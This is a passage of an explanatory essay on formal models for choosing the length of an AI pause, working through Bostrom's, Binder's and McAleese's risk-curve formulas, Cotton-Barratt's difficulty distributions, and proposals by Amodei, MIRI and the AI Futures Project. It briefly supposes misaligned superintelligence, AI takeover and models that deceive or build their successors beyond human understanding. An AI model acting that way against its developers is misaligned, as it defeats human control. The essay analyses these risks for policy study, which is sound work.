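# How long to slow AI down: decision models under uncertainty about how hard alignment is

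## The decision and its parts

An AI pause, or slowdown, is a deliberate delay in developing more capable AI, meant to make that development safer. Most calls for a pause are motivated by worry about loss of control, in which a system more capable than people at nearly everything pursues goals its makers never intended and they cannot stop it. Alignment research tries to prevent this by making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. That research takes time, so a few philosophers and economists have begun to study how long a pause should last. Each year of waiting gives alignment researchers more time but also has drawbacks.

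In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the companies that build the most capable models signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. They did not say how much time might be needed.

How long to delay depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk, as well as on how large the risk is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three advisers all consider a year's delay as bad as 3 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Adviser A puts the risk of going ahead today at 20 percent and expects each year of safety work to halve it. The first year of waiting would lower the risk by 10 points and the second by 5, but a third would lower it by only 2.5, so A waits two years. Adviser B also puts the risk at 20 percent but expects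 a year's work to lower it only to 19, so B would go ahead at once. Adviser C puts the risk at just 8 percent and expects it to halve each year, so C waits one year, longer than B, despite seeing much less danger.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the decision of how long to slow AI down to one faced by a patient with severe heart disease. The patient can have a risky bypass operation now or wait in the hope of a more skillful surgeon, but each day the disease carries a small chance of death.

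### What the models have in common

Most of the models center on a *launch*, the moment when someone deploys a superhuman AI system at scale, and treat it as a single, irreversible event. Bostrom concedes that AI may instead advance and be deployed continuously, with no such moment, but argues that the main considerations should still apply. The *pause length* is how long people deliberately delay launch, whether they stop work altogether or only slow it down.

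*Risk at launch* is the probability that launching on a given date causes a catastrophe. Every calculation starts from its value today, and estimates of that value differ widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several for a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about extinction from AI. In a 2023 survey, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has given a figure of 20 percent. These are personal judgments about somewhat different events, and none is tied to a launch date, which a timing model needs.

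How fast the risk falls depends on *safety productivity*, the amount that a unit of safety research time lowers it. The economist Li Gan builds a model around ignorance of this number in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan points out that extra time has value only if safety research turns it into protection, and that nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides.

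The *delay cost* is what is lost with each year of waiting. Authors count different losses. Bostrom counts deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that went well might prevent a large share of them. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, counts the chance that something else, such as bioweapons or nuclear war, destroys humanity before a superintelligent system can help defend it. Gan counts the services that AI companies' customers lose, and represents the lead over a rival developer as a fixed deadline. Comparing lives, extinction risk and lost services requires choosing a common unit. Gan does not choose one, and reports lost services and risk side by side.

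The last ingredient is uncertainty about the risk at launch and how fast research lowers it. Modelers usually express it through *alignment difficulty*, the amount of safety work needed to launch without catastrophe. Nobody knows that amount, so they assign probabilities to the possible amounts, which gives a *difficulty distribution*. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that researchers have already done enough, a 30 percent chance that they need up to five more years, and a 40 percent chance that they need longer. If launch fails whenever the work falls short, the risk at launch is 70 percent today and 40 percent after a five-year pause. Plotting that risk against pause length gives the *risk curve*.

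Uncertainty also creates a choice between two kinds of plan. A *fixed pause* has a length set in advance, whatever the evidence later shows. A *conditional rule* specifies, for each possible state of the evidence, whether to launch or keep waiting. The difference can be large even in a toy case. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be already solved or ten years from solved. Launching before it is solved causes a catastrophe with a loss of 100 units, and each year of delay adds a loss of 1 unit. Launching now has an expected loss of 50, and the best fixed pause is the full ten years, with a loss of 10. Now add a test that reveals after one year whether alignment is solved. The best rule is to wait for the result, then launch if alignment is solved and wait nine more years if it isn't. The loss is then 1 or 10 with equal chance, which averages 5.5. The reduction of 4.5 is the *value of information*,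 which is how much better the expected outcome is when the decision can respond to evidence.

*Regret* is the value lost by choosing one pause length when another would have been best. In the same case, someone who waits ten years and finds that alignment was solved from the start has a regret of 10. Someone who launches at once and finds that alignment was unsolved has a regret of 90, which is the 100 lost in the catastrophe minus the 10 that waiting would have lost.

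### Hazard rates

Several of the models describe danger as building up over time, using the *hazard rate* from the study of survival and accidents. This is the chance per unit of time that a bad event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month lasts a year. The cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if none happened earlier. This gap is trivial over short periods, but over ten years the same monthly hazard adds up to 1.2, which cannot be a probability, and the formula gives a probability of about 70 percent.

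Danger from AI can build up in two ways. *State hazard* comes from having a system of a given capability in the world. A model that companies use every day might act against its developers' intentions, and each further month of use adds to the risk. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger system, as when a company trains a new model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability increases, not on how long the increase takes. Gan compares the two to mountaineering, where each day spent at high altitude carries one danger and each stretch climbed carries another.

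Binder uses the older and broader terms state risk and transition risk. Binder's state risk includes all the other threats the world faces before superintelligence, so some of it falls under delay cost here.

Spreading the same advance over more months adds state hazard and does not reduce step hazard, so a slowdown in which nobody learns anything raises the total danger. In another example with invented numbers, the current system carries a state hazard of 0.25 percent a month, and the advance to its successor carries a total step hazard of 0.10. The combined hazard is 0.13 over one year, a 12.2 percent chance of catastrophe, and 0.16 over two years, a 14.8 percent chance. The slower route is safer only if the extra year of research cuts the step hazard by more than 30 percent. If research halves it, the two-year total is 0.11 and the chance of catastrophe is 10.4 percent. A complete pause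 suspends step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues to accumulate because the existing system is still running.

### The lengths people have proposed

The proposals now in circulation run from a couple of months to several decades, and they do not all delay the same thing.

The shortest figure, perhaps 60 to 90 days, comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for laws that include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Companies would have to wait that long before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next. The limit is meant to keep AI from designing its own successors without human intervention or understanding, which Amodei thinks may soon be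 possible and would be dangerous.

Making each model wait 60 to 90 days is different from pausing AI for that long. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates make the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, and Lifland considers both highly uncertain.

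Two months earlier, in September, Amodei (2026) hoped for a larger gain, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment. Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so developers could learn little about alignment from them. Current models provide much more evidence. In the terms above, Amodei is saying that safety productivity has risen, so a year of delay would reduce risk more now than it would have in 2023.

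The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reached a similar number by a different method. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, says that domestic pacing can buy "at most a year or so" because that is roughly how long China would need to catch up if American development halted. The US lead is only four to eight months, but the group expects catching up to take longer because Chinese companies get much of their progress from American models and algorithms, which would stop improving. The estimate is therefore based on China's progress and doesn't measure how much safety work is enough. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a 15 percent cap on the share of computing power that goes to capability research. They expect the cap to delay the period of fastest AI progress by about a year, which they call most likely insufficient to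 prevent an AI takeover, and they would use that year to put a more durable policy in place. For an international agreement, in which China would slow down too, the group's Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

MIRI's draft treaty has the longest horizon, "potentially decades". Scher and colleagues say a pause of around five years might reduce risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. Because experts disagree so much about how hard alignment is, they think governments should prepare for a long halt. They add that power concentration, misuse and mass unemployment also need solutions, and that nobody knows how long those will take either. Their halt is a conditional rule, though a loose one. Possible conditions for lifting it include an alignment field with a years-long record of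 solving its problems and an established consensus that the methods work. World leaders could also end the halt early if they decided a shorter one was acceptable. Scher and colleagues don't think one country can manage this alone, since they expect an American pause to gain only about six months.

### What a formal model adds

Each of these lengths depends on assumptions that its proposer states only in part. Amodei's year or two assumes that safety research is highly productive today. It also assumes some reason to stop there, which could be that a third year of research would yield much less or that the losses from further delay would be much larger. The AI Futures Project's year assumes that the losses from delay are tolerable until the rival draws level and prohibitive afterwards, so the answer is the same whether alignment is easy or hard. MIRI's decades assume a substantial probability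 that alignment needs a long research program, that the losses from delay stay small relative to the catastrophe for all that time, and that research in the later decades still achieves something. If alignment is so hard that thirty years of work would achieve little, uncertainty about its difficulty is a weaker argument for a thirty-year halt than it first appears.

Writing a model down means putting a value or a range on each of these inputs. Most of the values are still guesses, and in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommends that readers not fixate on the specific numbers and adds that other important factors lie outside the analysis. But someone who rejects MIRI's figure of decades can say whether they disagree with the difficulty distribution or the delay cost, change that one input, and see how much the recommended length changes.

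## The best delay when difficulty is known

If researchers knew that alignment needed exactly seven more years of work, the best pause would last seven years. Launching earlier would mean certain catastrophe, and launching later would add losses without adding safety. The simplest timing models assume weaker knowledge. In them, people know the risk of catastrophe for each launch date, but not whether a launch on that date would succeed. Adding the losses from delay makes it possible to find the best pause length with calculus.

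### Binder's condition

Binder's model is the simplest of these because its only goal is for humanity to survive and live with an aligned superintelligence. Humanity misses that goal if something else destroys it first, which has a hazard rate of λ (lambda) per year, or if the launch itself fails. S(t) is the probability that humanity is still here after t years, and P(t) is the probability that a system launched at that time is aligned, which is one minus the risk at launch. The probability that launching at time t turns out well is S(t) × P(t).

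Waiting a little longer changes both factors. S shrinks by a proportion λ each year. P grows by a proportion P′/P, where P′ is the amount that a year of safety work adds to it. The product rises as long as P grows proportionally faster than S shrinks, so waiting helps while P′/P > λ, and the best moment to launch comes when

P′/P = λ.

Suppose the chance of success is 60 percent today and would be 61.2 percent in a year. That is a proportional gain of 2 percent, so launching now would be right only if the combined chance of anything else destroying humanity during that year were above 2 percent.

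Binder then assumes that λ is constant and that the risk at launch, p, falls exponentially at a rate r, so that every year removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. A year's work now adds rp to the chance of success, and the condition becomes rp/(1 − p) = λ. Rearranged, it gives a threshold:

p = λ/(λ + r).

Humanity should delay launch as long as another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by more than that year's background hazard. In Binder's example, the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, so the threshold for launching is a risk of about 1 percent. Starting from a 50 percent risk, reaching that threshold would take about 38 years.

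Most decision makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's, which worries Binder. A government that fears nuclear war faces a larger λ than humanity does, because a war could destroy it and still leave people alive elsewhere. If it put its own hazard at 1 percent a year (an invented figure), its threshold would be about 9 percent and it would launch some 21 years sooner. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could sometimes increase the danger. A technique that cut the risk overnight from 30 percent to 5 would bring it below the government's threshold but not below humanity's, and the government would launch. This does harm only if something else, such as a treaty, would have made the government wait until the risk was lower than 5 percent. If the government would have launched at 9 percent anyway, the technique helped.

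The model also limits how long a pause can be worthwhile. As long as λ stays above some positive minimum, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the system, because the hazard will otherwise destroy it sooner or later. With a 50 percent chance of success today and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, even a perfectly safe launch 700 years from now would be no better than launching today. The limit is this long because such a small extinction hazard adds very little risk for each year of waiting.

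*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) makes the same comparison with a different risk curve. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment work removes about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. McAleese calls these estimates very uncertain. The decline is a straight line because several effects might roughly cancel out. Progress slows as the easy problems get solved, but the number of researchers grows and their experiments become more relevant as current systems come to resemble the dangerous ones. Since each year of work removes the same amount of risk, the best plan is to wait until the problem is solved, provided other dangers add less than a point a year. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add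 only about 0.0001 points a year, so the case for launching early depends on man-made dangers such as engineered pathogens.

### Counting individual deaths

Bostrom keeps the structure of this calculation but counts the deaths of people now alive, which continue during any pause whether or not humanity survives. The quantity to maximize is therefore the average number of years that a person now alive can expect to live. The base version of the model has these parts:

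- m₀ is the yearly hazard of death before launch. It equals 1/40, or 2.5 percent, which corresponds to 40 more years of life on average.
- m₁ is the yearly hazard after a successful launch. It equals 1/1400, or about 0.07 percent, which is close to the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. People would live another 1,400 years on average.
- p₀ is the risk at launch if launch happened today. A catastrophe kills everyone.
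- r is the rate at which safety work lowers that risk, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). If the work removes a fraction g of the risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g). Removing 8 percent a year, for example, means r ≈ 0.083.

Launching after t years gives a person an expected remaining life of

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁.

The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live before launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at launch, times the chance that launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow a successful launch.

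Suppose the risk is 50 percent. A launch today is then worth 0.5 × 1,400 = 700 years to the average person. Waiting a year brings a 2.5 percent chance of dying first, an expected loss of 17.5 years. The person also gains the year itself and the benefit of a year's safety work. If that work removes 2 percent of the risk, the benefit is about 14 years and the total gain is about 15, so launching now is better. If it removes 3 percent, the benefit is about 21 years and the total gain is about 22, so waiting is better.

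As time passes the balance shifts toward launching. There is less risk left to remove, and because launch is more likely to succeed, someone who dies just before it loses more. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero finds the point where gain and loss are equal. After canceling a common factor and writing p for the risk at that moment, this leaves m₁ − m₀(1 − p) + rp = 0, or

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

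This is Binder's threshold with ordinary mortality in the place of extinction, apart from the small m₁ in the numerator. Substituting p₀e^(−rt) for the risk and solving for t gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression inside the brackets is 1 or less, today's risk is at or below the threshold, so the best delay is zero. The next table shows the formula's results for an illustrative starting risk of 50 percent.

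| Share of risk removed each year | Launch once risk falls to | Best delay | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | none | 700 years |
| 3% | 44% | 4.4 years | 710 years |
| 8% | 22% | 9.6 years | 863 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 1,231 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1,330 years |

The best delay first grows with the speed of safety work and then shrinks. When the work is very slow, a year of it reduces risk too little to make up for the deaths during that year, so the best delay is zero. With a starting risk of 50 percent, this is true until the work removes about 2.3 percent of the risk a year. When the work is very fast, it is worth continuing until the risk is tiny, but that takes only a year or two. The longest delays, a little under ten years, come at about 7 or 8 percent a year, where progress is fast enough to outweigh the deaths but too slow to finish quickly.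 At 3 percent a year the pause barely matters, because waiting more than four years adds only 10 years to an expected 700.

The threshold p* doesn't depend on the starting risk p₀. If safety work removes 8 percent of the risk a year, someone who starts from 50 percent waits 9.6 years, someone who starts from 80 percent waits 15.3, and someone who starts from 95 percent waits 17.3, but all of them launch when the risk reaches 22 percent. A pessimist about today's risk therefore wants a longer pause than an optimist but, if they agree on r, should accept the same risk at launch. The planned launch date also stays the same when people redo the calculation. Five years into the 9.6-year pause, the risk has fallen and the threshold hasn't changed, so the remaining wait is 4.6 years.

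Bostrom tabulates the formula for starting risks from 1 to 99 percent. At a starting risk of 20 percent, the best delay is about eight months if safety work removes 10 percent of the risk a year, and 2.6 years if it removes half. At 1 percent, launching at once is best unless the work removes almost all the risk within a year. Waits of several decades appear only where the risk is close to certain and progress is close to nil. The longest, 58 years, is for a starting risk of 99 percent that falls by a thousandth of itself each year. (One cell of the table appears to be a misprint. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year it has 14.3 years, the same as its neighbor, where the formula gives 31.4.)

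If the mortality figures stand, a different risk curve wouldn't justify a much longer pause. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and researchers are certain to solve alignment completely in year T but make no progress before then. Launching now is worth 700 years. Waiting is worth less than that if T is more than about 29 years, because too many of the people now alive would die before the launch. A halt of many decades, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty contemplates, can't be best on this way of counting unless today's risk is well above 50 percent.

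The same risk curve can lead to opposite plans, depending on which losses from delay are counted. McAleese's curve falls in a straight line from 50 percent, by one point for each year of work, and each point is worth 14 expected years of life. On Bostrom's figures, a year of waiting loses 17.5 expected years and gives back 1, so launching at once is best. With Binder's extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the best plan is to wait the full 50 years.

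The model's constant hazard of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average remaining lifetime but puts the deaths in the wrong years. The actual 62 million deaths a year are a little under 0.8 percent of the world's roughly 8 billion people. Death rates are low for most people now alive and rise steeply with age, so about a third as many people would die in the first few years of a pause as in the model. If safety work removes 8 percent of the risk a year, using 0.8 percent instead of 2.5 would lower the threshold from 22 percent to about 8 and lengthen the best delay from 9.6 years to about 22. But 22 years is too long, because today's population would age and die at a higher rate over that time. The best delay for a realistic population is probably somewhere between 9.6 and 22 years.

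### The 97 percent result

The most quoted number in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, about 97 percent, comes from a simpler calculation that Bostrom calls the go/no-go model. The only options are to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Never launching leaves people with 40 more years on average. Launching with a probability x of killing everyone gives them an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

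If safety work achieves nothing (r = 0), the timing formula gives the same 97 percent threshold, p* = (m₀ − m₁)/m₀. Any progress lowers this threshold quickly. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, people should wait until the risk is below 19 percent, even though launching at 97 percent would still beat never launching. Given the model's assumptions, the 97 percent result rules out a permanent ban, but it does not show whether to launch now or pause temporarily.

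The cutoff depends heavily on the assumptions, most of all on the 1,400-year life expectancy. In Bostrom's variation where superintelligence adds only 20 years of life because aging turns out to be hard to stop, the cutoff falls from 97 percent to 33 percent. It rises again if life after launch is also much better than life now.

The model also counts only the expected lifetimes of people who already exist. Bostrom notes that the risk could equally represent the share of the population that dies at launch. On that reading, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies has the same value as the certainty that 97 percent of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. One reader of the online version objected that almost everyone would find the second outcome monstrous, and that the first is even worse for anyone who cares about future generations, since it would probably leave nobody to have children.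 The objection is to how the model values outcomes, so it also applies to the timing formula. At a 22 percent threshold, a 22 percent chance that everyone dies is likewise equivalent to the certain death of 22 percent of people.

The 97 percent cutoff applies to the chance of extinction. A misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher. Bostrom thinks it could plausibly be as high as 100 percent on these assumptions.

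### A burst of progress once the system exists

The base formula wrongly assumes that launch is possible today and that safety work is equally productive every year. The second assumption matters because Binder's condition is only local. It compares launching now with launching slightly later, so it can favor launching now even when waiting a year or two would be much better.

Bostrom's multiphase model splits the time before launch at the moment when artificial general intelligence (AGI) first becomes technically deployable. AGI here means a system with roughly human-level ability or better across the board, though the paper does not define it precisely. Before AGI is deployable, safety researchers can only develop theory and study weaker predecessors, without knowing which design will matter. Afterwards they can examine the real system in a controlled setting, look for failures, adjust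 it, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Safety progress should therefore jump, then slow as researchers use up the most promising ideas.

In the scenarios, safety work removes 5 or 10 percent of the remaining risk a year before AGI exists. Once AGI exists, the annual rate is 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the following five years, and 2 percent after that. If AGI were already available and the starting risk were 50 percent, the risk would fall to about 35 percent after 0.3 years and 26 percent after 1.3 years. Five more years of work at 5 percent a year would lower it only to about 20 percent.

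Putting that schedule into the base model and changing nothing else isolates the effect of the burst. With steady progress of 5 percent a year and a starting risk of 50 percent, the formula gives a best delay of 8.8 years and a 32 percent risk at launch. With the burst, the best delay falls to 1.3 years and the risk at launch falls to 26 percent.

The published results also assume that people discount the future by 3 percent a year, that life after launch is twice as good as life before it, and that people are averse to risk, so their pause lengths aren't directly comparable with those from the base formula. Bostrom counts the best pause from the moment AGI exists. Each column's starting risk is the risk of launching today, before any work done in the meantime. The rows differ in how long AGI takes to arrive and how much risk a year of work removes before then. The same rate applies to the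 five years after the burst.

| AGI arrives in | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years (5% a year after the burst) | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years, 5% a year | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 years, 5% a year | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years, 5% a year | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
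| 20 years, 10% a year | none | none | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The same few pause lengths keep recurring because the model assumes that progress slows sharply after 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. Another month of work is well worth the delay just before a slowdown but often isn't just after it, so the best stopping point tends to fall exactly on the boundary. The 1.3-year figure therefore mostly reflects an assumption. If the assumed burst lasted three years, many of the best pauses would be about three years long. The model does support the more general conclusion that people should pause for roughly as long as the burst lasts, and longer if the risk is still very high when it ends. For example, if AGI is available now and the starting risk is 80 percent, the risk is still about 42 percent after 1.3 years, so it is worth continuing through the next five years of slower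 work, which brings the risk down to 32 percent.

Pauses are shorter in the lower rows because much of the work is finished before AGI arrives. A risk that starts at 95 percent and falls by a tenth each year is under 12 percent after twenty years.

Next, Bostrom lets the decision maker speed up the arrival of AGI as well as choose the pause that follows. As many people die during a year of waiting before AGI as during a year of waiting after it, but the earlier year reduces risk less than a year during the burst. At low and moderate risk, the best plan is therefore usually to speed up AGI. Suppose the risk is 20 percent today, AGI is due in five years, and work removes 10 percent of the risk each year until then. If the arrival date can't change, the best plan launches after 5.3 years, at a risk of about 8 percent. If it can, the best plan is to get AGI at once and launch after a pause of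 1.3 years, at a risk of a little over 10 percent. The second plan avoids four years of deaths but adds about two percentage points of risk.

The further off AGI is, the more the best plan brings it forward, because hurrying then avoids more years of deaths. With a 50 percent risk today and AGI due in 20 years at 5 percent progress, the best plan is again to get AGI immediately and launch after 1.3 years, when the risk is 26 percent. Waiting for AGI to arrive on its default date and then pausing would cut the risk to about 10 percent but take almost 20 years longer. A very high starting risk makes more of the early safety work worth doing. At 95 percent, again with 5 percent progress, the best launch date is about ten years from now, whether AGI is due in five years or in 20. If it is due in five, the best plan lets AGI arrive on its default date and then pauses for about five years. If it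 is due in 20, the best plan launches ten years before the default date.

Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly toward AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it at scale. The argument for slowing down before deployment is fairly strong because it depends only on the claim that people learn more about a system's safety from the system itself than from its predecessors. Amodei gives a version of this claim as his reason for favoring a slowdown now but not in 2023. But no one has measured the size of the burst in safety progress, and its rates of 70 and 25 percent a year are assumptions.

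The case for reaching AGI quickly depends on more assumptions. One is that the burst of safety progress would be just as large if AGI arrived years early. The burst would be smaller if it depends on skills, tools or theory that researchers would have developed in the meantime. Another assumption, which may be the weakest, is that the pause will happen once AGI exists. A developer who hurries and then can't stop loses the early years of safety work and gets little of the burst. Bostrom considers a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he notes that any current lead is only a few months. That might cover the 3.6-month pause but not the 1.3-year one, which would need either the competitors' consent or a government able to impose it.

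## From beliefs about difficulty to a risk curve

Binder, McAleese and Bostrom each assume a risk curve, but nobody has ever observed one. People do have beliefs about how hard alignment is. The curve that follows from those beliefs depends on what people are unsure of, which could be the danger of launching today, the amount of work alignment needs, or how much a year of work achieves.

### Unsure of today's risk

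Suppose people agree on the rate r at which research lowers the risk but disagree about the starting risk p₀. The risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), which is proportional to p₀, so only the average of p₀ matters when choosing the length of a fixed pause. Someone who thinks today's risk is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent should plan the same fixed pause as someone who is sure it is 50 percent.

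That shortcut fails if the starting risk is correlated with the speed of research. It probably is, since a harder problem would mean both a higher starting risk and slower research. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the risk is equally likely to start at 10 percent or 90 percent. If it starts at 10 percent, it falls at a rate of 0.5 a year (about 39 percent of what remains), and if it starts at 90 percent, it falls at 0.05 a year (about 5 percent). The average risk after ten years is 27 percent. It would be 15 percent if the two rates were equally likely whatever the starting risk.

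### Unsure of the amount of work

Another approach assumes that alignment takes D years of work and uses a probability distribution over D, called the difficulty distribution. The risk at launch after t years is the probability that D is greater than t, so each year of pause lowers the risk by the probability that the solution arrives in that year.

Beliefs about difficulty can produce almost any falling risk curve. Someone who is sure that D is seven years gets a curve that drops all at once at year seven. Someone whose beliefs cluster around ten years gets an S-shaped curve, which falls little in the first few years and steeply around year ten. McAleese's straight line fits someone who gives a 50% chance that researchers have already solved the problem and spreads the other 50% evenly over 50 years.

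The exponential curve that Binder and Bostrom use can also be read as a belief about difficulty, though an odd one. A 50 percent risk that falls by 8 percent a year corresponds to believing that, if alignment is still unsolved, each year brings an 8 percent chance of solving it, no matter how many years have already passed. Someone who believed this would not take thirty years of failure as evidence that the problem is hard.

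If there is some chance that alignment is impossible, the curve levels off at that probability, and no pause can bring the risk below it.

### Unsure of safety productivity

The third possibility is that people don't know r. In that case, using the average rate gives badly wrong answers. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the risk is equally likely to fall at a rate of 0.05 or 0.5 a year, which averages 0.275. The table shows the share of the initial risk that remains.

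| Years of pause | If the rate is 0.05 | If the rate is 0.5 | Average of the two | At the average rate of 0.275 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 61% | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 78% | 8% | 43% | 25% |
| 10 | 61% | 0.7% | 31% | 6% |
| 20 | 37% | under 0.01% | 18% | 0.4% |

After ten years, 31 percent of the initial risk remains, five times what the average rate would give. The risk takes about 41 years to fall to 6 percent of its initial level.

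The reason is that if research is fast, with a rate of 0.5, it removes nearly all the risk within ten years, and further work has little left to remove. About 99 percent of the remaining risk then comes from the possibility that research is slow. The averaged curve therefore falls at a proportional rate of 0.275 at first but only 0.055 by year ten. For any spread of rates, the averaged curve is never below the curve for the average rate, because e^(−rt) is a convex function of r.

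A tenfold gap between the rates is plausible. McAleese's figure of one percentage point a year is 2 percent of a 50 percent risk. Others have guessed that a two-year pause, timed for when AI can automate safety research, would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about half, or about 29 percent a year. Some expect that how well a pause is managed could by itself change the pace of safety research more than tenfold.

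### When even the order of magnitude is unknown

The beliefs about difficulty used so far were invented. In a 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what someone should believe about a problem when they don't know its difficulty even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and concretely describing human values.

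He also treats difficulty as a threshold, D, this time measured in resources. If we plot the probability of each possible D on a logarithmic scale, where 1 to 10 takes up as much room as 10 to 100, the curve should be smooth and wide, probably with a single hump, because someone who knows this little has no reason to expect sharp peaks. Such a curve is roughly flat over any short stretch, so each doubling of resources within that stretch is about equally likely to contain D.

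If the problem could first plausibly yield at x resources and would surely have yielded by y, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

One more unit of resources adds 1/(z × ln(y/x)), so its value is inversely proportional to the resources already spent. Cotton-Barratt stresses that this formula is an approximation, and the plot can't be flat everywhere. In his example, treating it as flat rarely gives an error of much more than a factor of two over the central range.

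The conditions are stricter than they sound. As a rough test of ignorance, he suggests that no tenfold range of difficulties should hold more than 30 percent of the probability. A flat plot passes this test only if the hardest plausible case needs over 2,000 times as much work as the easiest. At a constant pace of work, that is roughly the range from one month to 180 years. Someone who is fairly confident that alignment needs between two and twenty years does not meet the test, and should write down that belief directly.

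The problem must also be a one-off, like a research question, not a known task repeated many times. The result also fails if the work includes a large predictable part, such as a fixed program of testing, because success is impossible until that part is finished, and much of the probability may fall just after it. If researchers have a slow method that is certain to work, the probability piles up at the point where that method would finish.

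Each equal cut in risk requires a pause to double the total work ever done, including the work done before the pause began. Suppose that alignment needs between 1 and 1,000 years of work at today's pace, that every doubling within that range is equally likely to be the one that suffices, and that the field has already done 10 years' worth. The chance that this is enough is one in three, so the risk of launching today is 67 percent. A ten-year pause doubles the total and lowers the risk to 57 percent. Lowering it by another ten points takes 20 more years, and the ten points after that take 40 more.

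This assumes that nobody can tell whether the problem is already solved. If researchers would recognize a solution and know they don't have one, they can rule out every difficulty up to 10. The risk today is then 100 percent, and each doubling removes 15 percentage points instead of 10. Alignment is probably between these two cases. Researchers can see many failures in current systems, but a method that looks sound on those systems may fail on a superhuman one.

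Cotton-Barratt also considers complete ignorance, where people have no idea even of the scale on which to measure difficulty. This leads to a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail. After z resources have been spent without success, the next unit has a chance α/z of success, where a larger α means a thinner tail. Uncertainty about productivity can lead to the same rule. If someone spreads belief over all rates, instead of just two, with an exponential distribution averaging 0.275, the share of risk left after t years is 1/(1 + 0.275t), or 27 percent after ten years. In later years, risk falls by a proportion that approaches 1/t a year, which is the Pareto rule with α = 1. The Pareto distribution assumes that the problem has a solution, which may not be true.

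Diminishing returns to work need not mean diminishing returns to time. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. Extra work is worth more in the early case because less work will be done in total, and he estimated from his colleagues' median guesses that it was about three times as valuable. When he instead assumed that total work grows exponentially and that anything added today raises all later work in proportion, work for the later case was about one and a half times as valuable. Guesses of how much more work the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, and he warns that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion.

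If the total work grows by the same percentage every year, each year adds the same fraction of a doubling, so the risk falls in a straight line. This is a better argument for McAleese's line than the hope that several effects cancel out. It holds only while the growth continues. If a pause also froze the size of the safety field, each extra year would again reduce the risk by less than the year before.

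### Does each extra year buy less or more?

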